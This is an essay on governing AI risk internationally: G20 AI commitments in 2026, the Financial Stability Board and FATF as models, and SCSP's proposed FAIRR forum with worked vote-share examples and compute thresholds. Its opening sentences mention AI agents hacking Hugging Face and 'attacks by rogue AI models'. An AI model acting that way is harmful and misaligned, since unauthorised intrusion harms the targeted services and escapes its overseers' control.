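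OpenAI's agents had already hacked Hugging Face when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters at Chapel Hill that governments should regulate actual harm, not theoretical harm. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, cited the recent attacks by rogue AI models and said governments should prepare for such risks together. The text she had just accepted did not provide for this, and she acknowledged that agreement among so many countries was not easy.

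### The nine objectives and the company pledge

Ministers also adopted the AI Prosperity Objectives, which the G20 (2026) published on the same day. There are nine, and each begins from the premise that workers need help to benefit from AI:

1. Develop qualifications, courses and training programmes in AI skills, in partnership with industry and universities.
2. Build a basic understanding of AI across the workforce, for example through internships and fellowships at companies that develop or use it.
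3. Promote and invest in apprenticeships and training on the job.
4. Give more students practical technical training, including access to powerful computers and research degrees funded by industry.
5. Teach AI to young people in ways suited to their age, and make sure that their teachers understand it.
6. Support lifelong learning and retraining for the whole workforce, including civil servants.
7. Open more routes into AI jobs for people at the start of their careers, with programmes that may include a promise of employment.
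8. Encourage governments and companies to share information voluntarily about technical training and the adoption of AI.
9. Support partnerships that promote clear communication about how employers are introducing AI and how workers can acquire the skills they need.

These are sensible aims, and critics of the Bletchley summit had complained that governments neglected AI's effects on workers. But ministers said only that they would "seek to" pursue them, taking national circumstances into account, and set no targets, dates or budgets. The information sharing in the eighth objective covers jobs and adoption, not incidents or dangerous capabilities.

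Companies can sign a matching pledge, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which is a short form. A company that signs it supports the nine objectives, promises to invest, "on a voluntary basis", in training and retraining, and says it will seek to expand hiring opportunities. The form has no question about how much the company will spend and no requirement to report what it has done.

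The Seoul commitments were voluntary too, but outsiders could name the companies that missed the deadline. A company that signed the Prosperity Compact would promise nothing about the safety of its models, and could reasonably claim to have kept its word just by continuing the training it already had.

The G20 did discuss one AI risk that week, at a separate meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors in Asheville, North Carolina. The chair of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, warned them that cyberattacks using AI were the most immediate threat to financial stability. In their statement, finance ministers supported investment in AI but called for stronger measures against financial crime that uses new technology, according to CADE's *G20 supports digital innovation while calling for stronger safeguards* (2026). The technology ministers in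 Chapel Hill had no specialised body comparable to the Financial Stability Board to bring such problems to them.

### The Miami summit

Leaders are due to meet on 14 and 15 December 2026 at Trump National Doral, a Miami resort owned by the president's family. The agenda follows the presidency's three themes. The hosts intend to ask the leaders to formally adopt the Carolina Principles, which so far have only ministers' backing. The principles would remain non-binding if adopted.

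AI may well come up beyond that. Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), a collection by leaders and heads of international organisations, includes articles by Xi Jinping on the need for "just, equitable" AI governance and by Andy Burnham on AI, climate and the G20's agenda for 2027. But there is no published plan for the leaders to consider a body for AI risk.

The difficult negotiations are about subjects other than AI. In July, two unnamed delegates told Patrick (2026, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*) that the United States wanted to remove language on poverty, the energy transition and gender from the leaders' declaration and concentrate on immigration, transnational crime, terrorism, foreign investment and trade. Discussions of crime and terrorism would be natural places to raise the misuse of AI, although the delegates did not mention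 it.

Members were still arguing about trade ten days before the summit. Базанов и Костина (2026), in *Заключить контакт*, an article in the Russian newspaper Izvestia, report that the United States wants new world trade rules that would in effect legitimise its tariffs, and that other members object. If leaders put AI and trade in one declaration, the tariff dispute could hold up a text on AI that everybody can accept.

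### The G20 as a host for a risk body

The best argument for using the G20 is the range of governments it brings together. According to the Carnegie Endowment, admitting the African Union raised the share of the world's population that the G20 represents from 65% to 80%. More importantly, the G20 regularly gives the American and Chinese leaders a reason to attend. At Chapel Hill, the two governments agreed on a text about AI even though relations between them were bad. Days earlier, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster had described leading American models as "distorted" and accused the United States of using safety limits to control the technology.

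Access to leaders is also valuable because an AI incident can involve the ministries for technology, defence, health and justice at once, and a head of government can instruct all of them. Sidiropoulos argues that agreement among G20 members can produce breakthroughs in formal international institutions. Even a modest G20 decision on AI might therefore have effects elsewhere.

The need for consensus limits how far such a decision can go. MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026) reported that in the same week China accepted the innovation text, it only partly agreed to the finance ministers' text because it objected to passages on trade imbalances and debt. Governments readily agreed to train workers because each already wanted to. A risk body would have to ask for things they might prefer to refuse, such as information about a dangerous model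 built on their territory or an outside review of their safety rules. The G20's agreements on AI since 2019 have not tested whether members would accept such requests.

The Johannesburg summit is only a partial example of how to work around a reluctant member. The others could adopt a declaration because the United States was absent. A government that attends and objects is harder to ignore, and a risk body formed without the United States or China would lack one of the two governments it most needed.

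The yearly change of agenda is a more serious handicap for this kind of work. Successive presidencies have focused their AI work on principles, small firms, international governance, inequality, African development and workers' skills. These were all reasonable subjects, but hardly any of the work continued under the next host. South Africa's task force lasted one year, so if it had been collecting reports of AI incidents, members would then have had to send them elsewhere.

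The 2019 AI Principles are the part of the G20's AI work that has lasted. Ministers at Chapel Hill still acknowledged them seven years and several changes of government later. Apparently a G20 agreement can survive hosts with very different politics if it requires little of them and needs no one to run it. A risk body would need people to run it, so the G20 would be much better suited to founding one than to managing it. Leaders could set up the body and give it a mandate, but its staff and programme would have to be independent of the presidency.

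No such decision is likely while the United States holds the chair and opposes new institutions for AI. Britain can put the subject on the agenda in 2027, but it would have to persuade the United States, which could still block a joint text.

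## The Financial Stability Board and the Financial Action Task Force as models

Financial regulators faced the same problem decades before AI regulators did. Harm crosses borders, but each government supervises only the firms on its own territory. Governments responded by creating two bodies that are not based on treaties. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial regulators. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and publicly lists countries that fall short. SCSP's plan for FAIRR borrows from both, and several other plans for an AI body copy one or the other.

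### How the G20 created the FSB

The FSB began as the Financial Stability Forum, which the G7's finance ministers and central bank governors set up in 1999. The forum collected the existing international standards for sound finance and chose 12 to promote worldwide. According to Brookings' *The Governance of the Financial Stability Board* (2016), the forum soon had a legitimacy problem because the countries whose practices it hoped to improve were not members.

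In November 2008, during the financial crisis, G20 leaders called for the Financial Stability Forum to expand its membership. In April 2009 they re-established it as the Financial Stability Board (FSB), with a broader mandate. The change took only about five months, but the G20 was enlarging an organisation that had already been working for ten years. A new AI body would have no existing organisation to build on, unless governments formed it from the network of AI safety institutes.

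The members of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) are the 19 G20 countries and a few other financial centres, such as Singapore and Switzerland, each represented by its finance ministry, central bank or regulators. Its members also include the European Commission, the European Central Bank, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the bodies that write financial standards. The FSB argues that its members can carry out what they agree because their representatives hold the necessary powers at home.

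Larger economies have more seats on the FSB. The *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012) bases the number on the size of a country's economy, its financial markets and its national arrangements for financial stability. In the 2018 member list, ten countries, including the United States, China, India and Brazil, have three authorities each, while Singapore and Hong Kong have one. The extra seats give a large country more voices in the discussion, but they do not let it outvote a smaller member, because the Plenary, which takes all the decisions, works by consensus.

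The FSB's procedural guidelines (2021) cover even the seating at meetings. If a country sends two or three authorities, one of them sits in the back row, with the same right to speak. When the European Central Bank gained a second place at the table in 2016, France, Germany and Italy agreed to take turns giving up one of theirs. A more useful rule in the guidelines normally gives members at least eight weekdays to comment on a document in writing. The staff assume that anyone who stays silent has nothing to add, so a member that dislikes a text has to object openly and on time.

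The FSB also has the continuity that the G20 lacks. Its chair serves three years and can serve three more. Its permanent secretariat is at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, and its charter requires enough staff on open-ended contracts to preserve institutional memory. The FSB reports to the G20, but a new G20 presidency does not replace the FSB's staff or committees.

### What the FSB can make its members do

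The Financial Stability Board's charter creates no legal obligations, but members promise to implement international financial standards, undergo periodic peer reviews and take part in monitoring. One standing committee looks for weaknesses in the financial system, another works on regulatory policy, and a third checks whether members have done what they agreed to do.

The FSB has no power over any bank and relies on national law for its influence. Every year, for example, it publishes a list of about 30 banks whose failure could damage the world economy. National regulators then require those banks to hold extra capital.

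Andrew Bailey, the FSB's chair and governor of the Bank of England, told the G20 that FSB members had not carried out agreed reforms fully, consistently or on time, according to FindKnowDo's *FSB Chair Calls for Full Implementation of Global Financial Reforms*. His example was Basel III, the bank capital rules that regulators drew up after the 2008 crisis. In October 2026 an FSB peer review also found gaps in members' arrangements for temporary public loans to a failed bank while the authorities deal with it. Each government decides whether to close the gaps that peer review finds.

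A powerful member can slow the FSB down too. In July 2025 the FSB delivered a plan on climate risks to the financial system but paused further policy work on those risks, amid what Reuters described as a retreat by the United States. Permanent staff can keep a programme going when the host changes, but they can't protect it if its most important member withdraws support.

Coordination also tends to come only after national rules exist. Scott (2023), in *Financial Stability Board Roundtable Speech by Hal Scott*, proposed that G20 governments send the FSB any draft rules with effects abroad, so that other members could comment before the rules took effect. His organisation had suggested the same in 2011. The idea is attractive for AI because fewer governments have detailed rules that they would have to undo.

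### From a FATF visit to the public list

The FATF puts much more pressure on countries than the FSB does. The G7 founded it in 1989, and it has about 40 members. Together with nine regional partner bodies, it covers more than 200 countries and territories, most of which had no say when its founders wrote the first standards. Its 40 standards, called Recommendations, deal with matters such as checking customers' identities and reporting suspicious payments.

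South Africa's case shows how an assessment works. It took six years from the visit to the end of the listing.

1. **The visit.** The country first sends documents on its laws. A team of specialists from other countries then spends two or three weeks there, interviewing officials, police, prosecutors and banks. The assessors came to South Africa in October and November 2019.
2. **The report.** Assessors grade the country's laws against each Recommendation, and also grade 11 practical results, such as whether prosecutors convict money launderers. The country can dispute the draft before members discuss and publish it. South Africa's report came out in October 2021. The country fell well short on 20 of the 40 Recommendations, and none of its 11 practical results earned better than a moderate grade.
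3. **A period to improve.** A country with poor enough grades normally gets a year to fix the main problems before the FATF decides whether to list it. South Africa hurriedly passed two laws at the end of 2022.
4. **The list.** The FATF announces its decisions three times a year. In February 2023 it put South Africa on the "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring, with a plan of 22 actions that the government had agreed to complete.
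5. **The way off.** The country reports regularly on its progress. Once it appears to have finished, assessors return to see whether the changes are real and likely to last. South Africa left the list in October 2025, along with Burkina Faso, Mozambique and Nigeria.

The FATF also keeps a "black list", which in October 2025 contained Iran, Myanmar and North Korea. It calls on all countries to apply stricter checks to business with these three, and to go further against Iran and North Korea. It makes no such call for countries on the grey list. Banks and investors decide for themselves how to react to a grey listing, although EU law requires extra checks on business with countries on the EU's own high-risk list, which largely follows the FATF's.

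An AI body could use two features of the process without adopting any list. Assessors judge results as well as laws, so a government cannot pass just by enacting a good law. The exit conditions are also specific and known in advance, unlike the standard for "intolerable" risk in the Seoul commitments.

The FATF is less even-handed with powerful countries. In 2016 its assessors gave the United States the lowest grade for its rules on identifying the real owners of companies, a serious weakness in a country with so many shell companies. The United States did well enough on other measures to avoid the list. In February 2023 the FATF suspended Russia's membership over the invasion of Ukraine, but did not list Russia, despite Ukraine's repeated requests.

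### What a listing costs a country

The largest well-known estimate comes from an IMF paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), which covers 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Grey-listed countries often have other economic problems, so Kida and Paetzold used a machine-learning method to choose which of many other factors to control for. They found that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. In separate estimates, foreign direct investment fell by 3.0% of GDP, purchases of shares and bonds by 2.9%, and other flows, such as bank loans, by 3.6%.

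These effects are enormous and should be treated with some caution. The method can only account for factors that have been measured. If investors were already leaving because they had noticed corruption or political trouble that wasn't in the data, the estimate would wrongly include part of their departure in the effect of the list.

*The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) compared payments between countries from 2004 to 2014, using records from SWIFT, the messaging network through which banks arrange international payments. The number of payments a grey-listed country received from abroad fell by up to 10%, while the number it sent did not change. These data reflect banks' decisions about whether to handle each payment, so they are much closer to how grey-listing takes effect, but the number of payments is a poor measure of how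 much money a country lost.

Other researchers found little or no effect. In *Bank Secrecy in Offshore Centres and Capital Flows*, Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro (2017) examined 126 countries between 1996 and 2014 and found no general effect of FATF listing on international bank flows. In *Did Blacklisting Hurt the Tax Havens?*, Kudrle (2009) compared banking data from before and after international bodies blacklisted tax havens from 2000 onwards, and found no substantial and consistent damage. A possible reason is that a reputation for secrecy attracts some customers and deters others.

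The studies are hard to compare because they measure different flows, and the older lists named many small offshore centres whose business depended on secrecy. Listing probably does harm an ordinary emerging economy that needs foreign loans, but the 7.6% figure is too uncertain to use as a forecast for any one country.

A listing can also matter because governments fear it. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) found that listed countries were quicker to criminalize terrorist financing in line with FATF standards, particularly if they were closely tied to international markets. This is good evidence that lists change laws, but weaker evidence that they reduce crime. *Anti-Money Laundering: The World's Least Effective Policy Experiment?* (Pol, 2020) estimated that the authorities intercept only about 0.1% of criminal money. Estimates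 of the total amount of criminal money are largely guesswork, but the share intercepted would have to be many times higher than 0.1% to count as a success.

### Does AI meet the same conditions?

Suppose a German bank handles dollar payments for a bank in a country on the FATF's grey list. If drug money gets through, regulators can fine the German bank. HSBC agreed to pay US authorities $1.9 billion in 2012 after Mexican cartels had laundered money through it. A careful bank will therefore ask for more documents, charge more or close the account, without any instruction from the FATF.

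AI companies and their investors have no similar reason to avoid a country with weak safety rules, and may even save money by going there. SCSP expects investors to shun countries with poor reviews, but this would require a law, such as one that makes a company liable for using an AI supplier from a listed country. The EU can already keep certain AI products off its market, but it judges the product and its provider, not the country's whole system of oversight.

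Most international payments need a bank with access to a major currency, so a few large banks can make such payments difficult for a whole country. Advanced chips are a similar bottleneck for frontier AI, and Belfield's proposed sales agreement would use that bottleneck in much the same way.

Downloadable models, which are only months behind the best closed ones at hacking, badly weaken this condition. Controlling chips could delay new dangerous models but could not withdraw those already released. Websites that host models are a partial substitute for banks because they can remove a file, but people who already have a copy can share it elsewhere.

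The people who sell harmful AI services are easier to reach. The voice-cloning firm in the opening example needs customers, a server and usually some way to take payments. A public list of countries that tolerate such firms could give payment companies and hosting providers a reason to check their clients in those countries. Such a list would be closer to what the FATF already does than a list based on the dangers of countries' frontier models.

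A bank supervisor can inspect loans and accounts, and banks prepare many of these figures under common rules. An AI model's abilities are harder to observe, because someone has to test for them and a weak test can miss them. Developers also use models internally before anyone outside the company knows what they can do. Even the British institute needs a company's consent to test its models. Assessors from other countries would have even less access, especially if a government regarded the model as a military secret.

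FATF's lists would also be hard to copy for AI because they work best on countries that need foreign banks more than the banks need them. Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, the countries least likely to accept a poor rating from a committee of other states. An AI list that left both out would miss most frontier models, and one that included them would probably lose their support.

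The FSB's method depends less on punishment than the FATF's, but it requires regulators with legal powers. A national AI institute that can only request access to a model cannot implement a standard as a banking supervisor can. New laws in California, New York and the EU have begun to create such powers. Until more governments have them, an AI version of the FSB could compare test results and review national practice, but would have trouble producing rules like the extra capital requirements for large banks.

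### Earlier plans for an AI body

Policy researchers have proposed bodies of this kind since at least 2019. *Digital Platforms Require a Global Governance Framework* (Fay, 2019), an essay for the Canadian think tank CIGI, suggested a Digital Stability Board modelled directly on the FSB. In 2020, when Saudi Arabia held the G20 presidency, *Coordinating Committee for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Jelinek, Kerimi and Wallach, proposed a permanent committee within the G20.

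In 2023, Bremmer and Suleyman's *The AI Power Paradox* also called for a Geotechnology Stability Board, and *International Governance of Civilian AI*, by Trager and colleagues, called for an International AI Organization. The most recent plan, Alden and Chan's *Towards a Johannesburg declaration on AI governance* (2025), is less ambitious. It asks G20 leaders for a declaration rather than a new institution.

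| Proposal | Task | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Stability Board (Fay) | Coordinate standards for data, online platforms and AI, and look for emerging harms | Recommendations that national regulators apply |
| Coordinating Committee (Jelinek and colleagues) | Map AI threats, connect existing bodies and prepare for crises | Recommendations and joint action plans |
| Geotechnology Stability Board (Bremmer and Suleyman) | Keep fast changes in AI from destabilising countries and relations between them | Coordinated action by national regulators |
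| International AI Organization (Trager and colleagues) | Check whether each country's oversight of AI meets common standards | Members refuse imports that rely on AI from uncertified countries |
| Johannesburg declaration (Alden and Chan) | Set common priorities and support the UN's AI bodies | Action plans that leaders order from their governments |

Fay's board would bring officials and standard-setters together with civil society. It would cover much more than AI, since online platforms and the use of personal data were the main worries in 2019. This breadth is a weakness in an FSB-style body. Financial regulators share a profession and a reasonably clear aim, whereas officials responsible for privacy, election advertising and AI safety often work in different ministries and have different aims.

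Jelinek and colleagues give the most detailed plan for a G20 committee. They divide AI risks into direct threats, such as cyberattacks and accidents, and slower damage to jobs, privacy and the balance of power between the state, the economy and society. The committee would monitor both kinds, warn governments early and prepare crisis plans. Its work would also cover security, which the G20 normally leaves to others. It would look for gaps and conflicts among existing rules rather than write new ones, though it could prepare treaties for governments to negotiate.

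The proposed committee would have a charter, heads of government as members and two or more chairs who changed every year. The FSB's members are specialists who meet several times a year, but heads of government have little time for AI and yearly chairs bring new priorities, so the committee would repeat part of the problem it was meant to solve. Jelinek and colleagues foresaw that the G20 might refuse to pay for such a body, so they suggested starting with a voluntary but recurring Coordinating Forum. The forum would discuss the goals and design of the later committee and issue joint declarations after its debates. The AI summits came to resemble this forum, but they were outside the G20 and did not grow into the committee.

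Bremmer and Suleyman share the FSB's concern with stability but apply it to international politics. Their board would bring together national regulators and standard-setting bodies. They treat AI companies as powers whose cooperation governments need. They also borrow the idea of "macroprudential" regulation, under which regulators look for dangers to the whole financial system and not just to one bank. This approach makes sense for AI because many companies may rely on the same model, but there are no agreed measures of danger comparable to a bank's debt or capital.

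The proposal by Trager and colleagues is the closest to the FATF. Their organisation would certify countries and leave each government to license its own companies. Members would refuse imports whose production involved AI from uncertified countries, and could also deny those countries the specialised inputs needed to develop AI. This would give businesses a reason they otherwise lack to care about a country's grade. But customs officials would have to know which AI system helped to design or make a product, which is much harder to find out than the product's country of origin.

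Alden and Chan want to avoid a split between G7-led and China-led standards, and a set of new UN bodies without enough money or staff to be useful. They would ask G20 leaders to set out how each member will support the UN's scientific panel and its dialogue on AI. Their plan is the easiest to adopt, but it depends entirely on someone following up the action plans, which the G20's rotating presidencies have rarely done for AI.

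### What the FSB told the G20 about frontier AI in 2026

The FSB has begun to work on frontier AI itself. It was already monitoring how financial firms use AI, and sent the G20 a report on this in October 2025. Bailey's letter to finance ministers and central bank governors, published on 31 August 2026, went much further. According to Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system*, it was a departure from his two previous letters, which dealt with matters such as the Middle East conflict and private credit.

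Bailey's immediate concern was cyberattacks. Muncaster (2026), in *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*, quotes him as saying that frontier AI could change their speed, scale and cost, and so undermine confidence across the financial system. Many banks rely on the same few technology suppliers, so one successful attack could disrupt a lot of them at once. Bailey asked firms to prepare for that and to be able to restore important systems and data from "bare metal", meaning machines with nothing installed.

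He also warned of a danger from investment in AI. Share prices of AI-related companies were high, some investors had borrowed heavily to buy shares, and AI companies and large cloud providers had invested in one another. A fall in one company's value could therefore spread to others and across borders, according to a summary of the letter by Regulation Tomorrow (2026). Governments created the FSB to deal with this kind of problem, and its members have the data and legal powers to act on it.

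Bailey's request about AI models was more unusual. He wrote that many countries still lacked safeguards on the development, release and deployment of advanced models, and that closing these gaps should be a global priority (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). "The risks associated with frontier AI will not respect national borders," he wrote (quoted in Roland, 2026, *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*). He called on governments to support the safe and responsible release of models. The FSB (2026) said it was considering what it could do itself within its mandate and expertise.

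That mandate is a serious limit because finance ministries and central banks can tell a bank to prepare for an attack, but they usually cannot tell an AI developer to delay a model. Bailey had to ask the G20 for action by other parts of government, and the technology ministers who met in Chapel Hill the same week did not agree on any safeguards of this kind.

Bailey sent his next letter, published on 12 October, to the same ministers and governors before a meeting in Bangkok. *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) reported that it came with final "sound practices" for the responsible adoption of AI in finance. The FSB had proposed 12 practices for senior managers in June and revised them after a public consultation, whose opening Investment Week covered in *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions* (2026). Safe adoption will remain on the FSB's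 agenda in 2027.

The FSB prepared its October reports, including the one on AI, at the request of the American G20 presidency. The same administration had opposed new organisations to oversee AI development, but it was apparently willing to use an existing body for narrower work on AI, particularly one it already knew and whose recommendations it could decline to follow.

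## The proposed Forum on AI Risk and Resilience

SCSP proposed the Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR) in September 2023. It modelled the forum partly on the Financial Stability Board (FSB), but wanted large AI companies to vote on standards alongside governments. No government appears to have taken up the plan, but its membership and voting rules are specific enough to test with numerical examples.

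### Who wrote the proposal

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Yll Bajraktari founded SCSP in 2021 as a non-profit to make the United States more competitive in AI and other new technologies. Bajraktari told the US Senate in *Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari* that they modelled it on a project that Henry Kissinger and Nelson Rockefeller led in the late 1950s.

SCSP's *Governance of Generative AI* (2023), a memo to the US president and Congress, proposes FAIRR and includes an appendix on it. SCSP signed the memo as an organisation, and Rama Elluru, its senior director for society, spoke for it in the announcement, *Special Competitive Studies Project Releases Generative AI Governance and Foreign Policy Memos* (2023). The full report, with six memos on subjects from the economy to intelligence, came out on 12 September.

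In *Generative AI* (2023), the report that proposed FAIRR, SCSP thanks the two heads of a task force for bringing together "some of the major frontier model companies" and researchers to inform its work. Companies that stood to gain votes in FAIRR may therefore have influenced the report, so the case for giving them votes deserves close scrutiny.

In its memo, SCSP listed five actions "in order of urgency" and put FAIRR last, after protecting elections from fake media, helping US regulators identify the AI uses that matter most, restricting foreign platforms such as TikTok, and considering a central AI authority. SCSP still wanted the United States to work with Britain to make FAIRR a central result of the Bletchley summit, which was less than two months away.

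### What FAIRR would look like

SCSP wanted FAIRR to build a "governance floor", a set of minimum rules on non-state misuse, societal harm and sovereignty disputes. Members would agree on the rules as soft law, and each country's regulators would implement them independently.

| Part of the design | What SCSP proposed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| State members | The G20's members, plus any other state that is home to a developer above a compute threshold | The threshold |
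| Company members | Full votes for developers above the threshold | Whether companies that reach it later can join |
| Expert advisers | One or more committees of academics and civil society experts | Who would choose them |
| Checks | Peer review of national regulators by other members | How often, and what would be published |
| Funding | Mostly from governments, in line with their votes, with a smaller part from companies | The size of the budget |

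FAIRR would have a secretariat, which the G20 lacks. SCSP relied on the G20 for legitimacy and a ready-made list of founding members. Jelinek and colleagues, who had proposed a G20 committee on AI three years earlier, thought the G20 itself would need more permanent institutions before other countries would trust it in such a role.

SCSP was worried that people would think companies had bought influence in the forum, so it proposed that they fund only a minority of the budget. The companies would divide that amount according to market capitalisation, the total value of a company's shares. This formula needed more work even in 2023, because OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares and the market value of Google's parent company depends heavily on advertising.

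### Why SCSP wanted China to join

Part of the case for including China was that FAIRR, like the FSB, would need to cover enough of the world economy to give even non-members a reason to follow its rules. SCSP also quoted Jonathan Berry, then Britain's AI minister, who thought it would be "absolutely crazy" to split AI safety regulation between two blocs.

SCSP also had a tactical reason for giving China a seat in FAIRR. A government that dislikes the rules in one international body can turn to a friendlier one, a practice called forum shopping. SCSP thought that a seat would make it harder for China to gather other countries around rules hostile to American interests, even if FAIRR itself became deadlocked. It cited the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, an Asia-Pacific trade agreement, as evidence that China could take advantage of a gap left by others. It wanted to include the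 United Arab Emirates (UAE) for a similar reason.

The proposal fits a little awkwardly with the rest of SCSP's work. In SCSP's *Special Competitive Studies Project Releases Fall Report* (2023), Bajraktari described competition between the United States and China as "the defining feature of world politics today". SCSP noted that rivals can still cooperate, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they pooled medical research and helped to create the international nuclear agency. But a Chinese official who read the memo would see that SCSP expected even a deadlocked forum to serve American interests.

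Events since 2023 have weakened the tactical argument. China endorsed the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations and accepted the G20's innovation text at Chapel Hill. Yet by August 2026, according to Brookings, it wanted to build alternative institutions for AI governance. Taking part in the summits did not prevent this. FAIRR might have done better because it would have given China votes on the rules, which the summits did not, but there is no evidence either way. The economic argument has held up better, because a standard without China would still not cover one of the two countries where most frontier developers are based.

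### How the votes would work

SCSP called its voting system "double-weighted". States as a group would have twice as many votes as companies. The states would divide their votes in proportion to the number of qualifying companies each hosts, but every state would have at least one vote. SCSP did not explain how to combine this minimum with the proportional shares.

Suppose, for illustration, that FAIRR has 22 state members (the G20's 21 members and the UAE) and 12 company members, of which six are American, four Chinese, one French and one Emirati. The French company counts only for France, although the EU has its own G20 seat and might claim it too.

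One way to apply the rule is to share the votes first and then top up any state that has less than one:

1. Each company starts with one vote, so the companies have 12 and the states have 24.
2. The states share their 24 votes by number of companies. The United States gets 12, China eight, and France and the UAE two each.
3. The other 18 members have no companies and so no votes. Each of them receives the minimum of one, which brings the states' total to 42.
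4. The companies need half as many votes as the states, so their total rises from 12 to 21, or 1.75 votes each.

The alternative is to give every state one vote and share the rest by number of companies. The companies keep 12 votes and the states 24. After each state has received its one vote, only two remain, and the United States gets one of them.

| Members (invented example) | Votes with top-up | Share | Votes with base vote | Share |
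|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and 6 companies | 12 + 10.5 = 22.5 | 36% | 2 + 6 = 8 | 22% |
| China and 4 companies | 8 + 7 = 15 | 24% | 1.67 + 4 = 5.67 | 16% |
| France and 1 company | 2 + 1.75 = 3.75 | 6% | 1.17 + 1 = 2.17 | 6% |
| UAE and 1 company | 2 + 1.75 = 3.75 | 6% | 1.17 + 1 = 2.17 | 6% |
| 18 members without a company | 18 | 29% | 18 | 50% |
| Total | 63 | 100% | 36 | 100% |

Both methods fit SCSP's wording. The top-up method would give the American and Chinese sides together about 60% of the votes. The base-vote method would give them 38%, and the 18 members without a company would have half of the votes.

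The base-vote method also stops working if fewer than 11 companies qualify, because 22 states would then have fewer than 22 votes to share. That could easily happen if Belfield's estimate of five to ten relevant companies is right.

SCSP also did not say what majority a decision would need. If a simple majority were enough, the 12 companies and the US government would have 33 of the 63 votes under the top-up method, and could pass a standard that all 21 other state members opposed. Under the base-vote method, the companies would need the support of at least five governments.

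Requiring a two-thirds majority would stop the companies and the US government from deciding alone. Under the top-up method, however, the United States and its companies could block anything, since they would have more than a third of the votes. With any higher threshold, the companies could block a standard that every government supported. If FAIRR decided by consensus, as the FSB does, the voting weights would hardly matter and any single company could block a decision.

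SCSP wanted governments to stay dominant so that public interests came first. Its two-to-one ratio achieves this under a simple majority when governments agree, but the companies could decide the result when they don't.

Companies would not always vote with their home governments. In 2026 the US government temporarily blocked foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, so the company and the government could plausibly vote against each other. Chinese companies would probably find it harder to vote against their government. If so, China's 24% in the top-up example would be a more reliable voting bloc than the American 36%.

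### Who would qualify under the compute threshold

SCSP proposed basing membership on the number of operations a developer had used to train its model, but did not set a threshold. Its one example of a model that could qualify its home country for a seat was the UAE's Falcon 40B, released in May 2023.

A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations used to train a model as six times its parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) times the number of text fragments in its training. Falcon 40B had 40 billion parameters and was trained on about a trillion fragments, which gives roughly 2.4 × 10^23 operations. A threshold low enough to include it would be about 40 times below the 10^25 operations used in the EU's AI Act, and about 400 times below 10^26.

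A threshold that low would now admit a great many developers. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would qualify by the end of 2028 even at a threshold of 10^25. The number of companies would be smaller, because many train several models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, has similarly concluded that rules with a compute threshold must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

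That suggests a much higher figure, such as 10^26. But on 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Anthropic could keep its seat with one model above that threshold, and it may well have one. A more efficient developer without such a model would have no vote, however dangerous its systems were.

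backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the online forum LessWrong, called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that depend on checking compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic had spoken only of "most" models, and that the most dangerous capabilities may still need more than 10^26 operations. This is a fair defence of compute as a rough guide to danger today. It is a weaker defence of any fixed number, because better algorithms keep reducing what a given capability costs.

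The growing number of large models is a reason to raise the compute threshold, while more efficient training is a reason to lower it. No single figure can keep the forum small and also include every developer of highly capable models. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 paper, recommends the best response, which is for regulators to update their thresholds and combine them with other measures.

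One possible measure is pretraining loss, which indicates how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in November 2026 that companies use it, with other measurements, to set common limits on their models. Loss describes the model rather than the resources spent on it. But Kaplan notes that it leaves out the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Test results from AI safety institutes would be closer to what a forum on risk needs to know, if the institutes had access to the models.

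Outsiders also struggle to find out how much compute a company has used. On 30 November, four days before Anthropic's disclosure, former Trump administration AI adviser David Sacks said leading models used roughly 10^27 operations (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). That may be true of the largest models, but it is at least ten times too high for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Sacks was criticising a proposed US law with a threshold of 10^25 operations, which he thought would eventually burden start-ups far from the frontier (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

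Whereas a law that imposes duties gives a company a reason to stay below the threshold or report a low figure, FAIRR would hand out votes, which would give it a reason to report a high figure or even to train a model for longer than is useful. The forum would have to check the figures, and SCSP did not say who would do this.

A rough threshold would be good enough for deciding whom to invite to a discussion, since an unnecessary guest does little harm, but it is much less suitable for deciding who votes. It would also do little about the misuse of small models. A firm that offers cheap voice cloning would probably fall far below any threshold high enough to keep the forum manageable, and its home state would have no seat unless it belonged to the G20 or hosted a larger developer.

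### Should companies have votes?

A company with a vote helps write the rules for its own products. SCSP recognised the danger of corporate capture when it discussed funding, but votes would give companies more direct influence than paying part of the budget.

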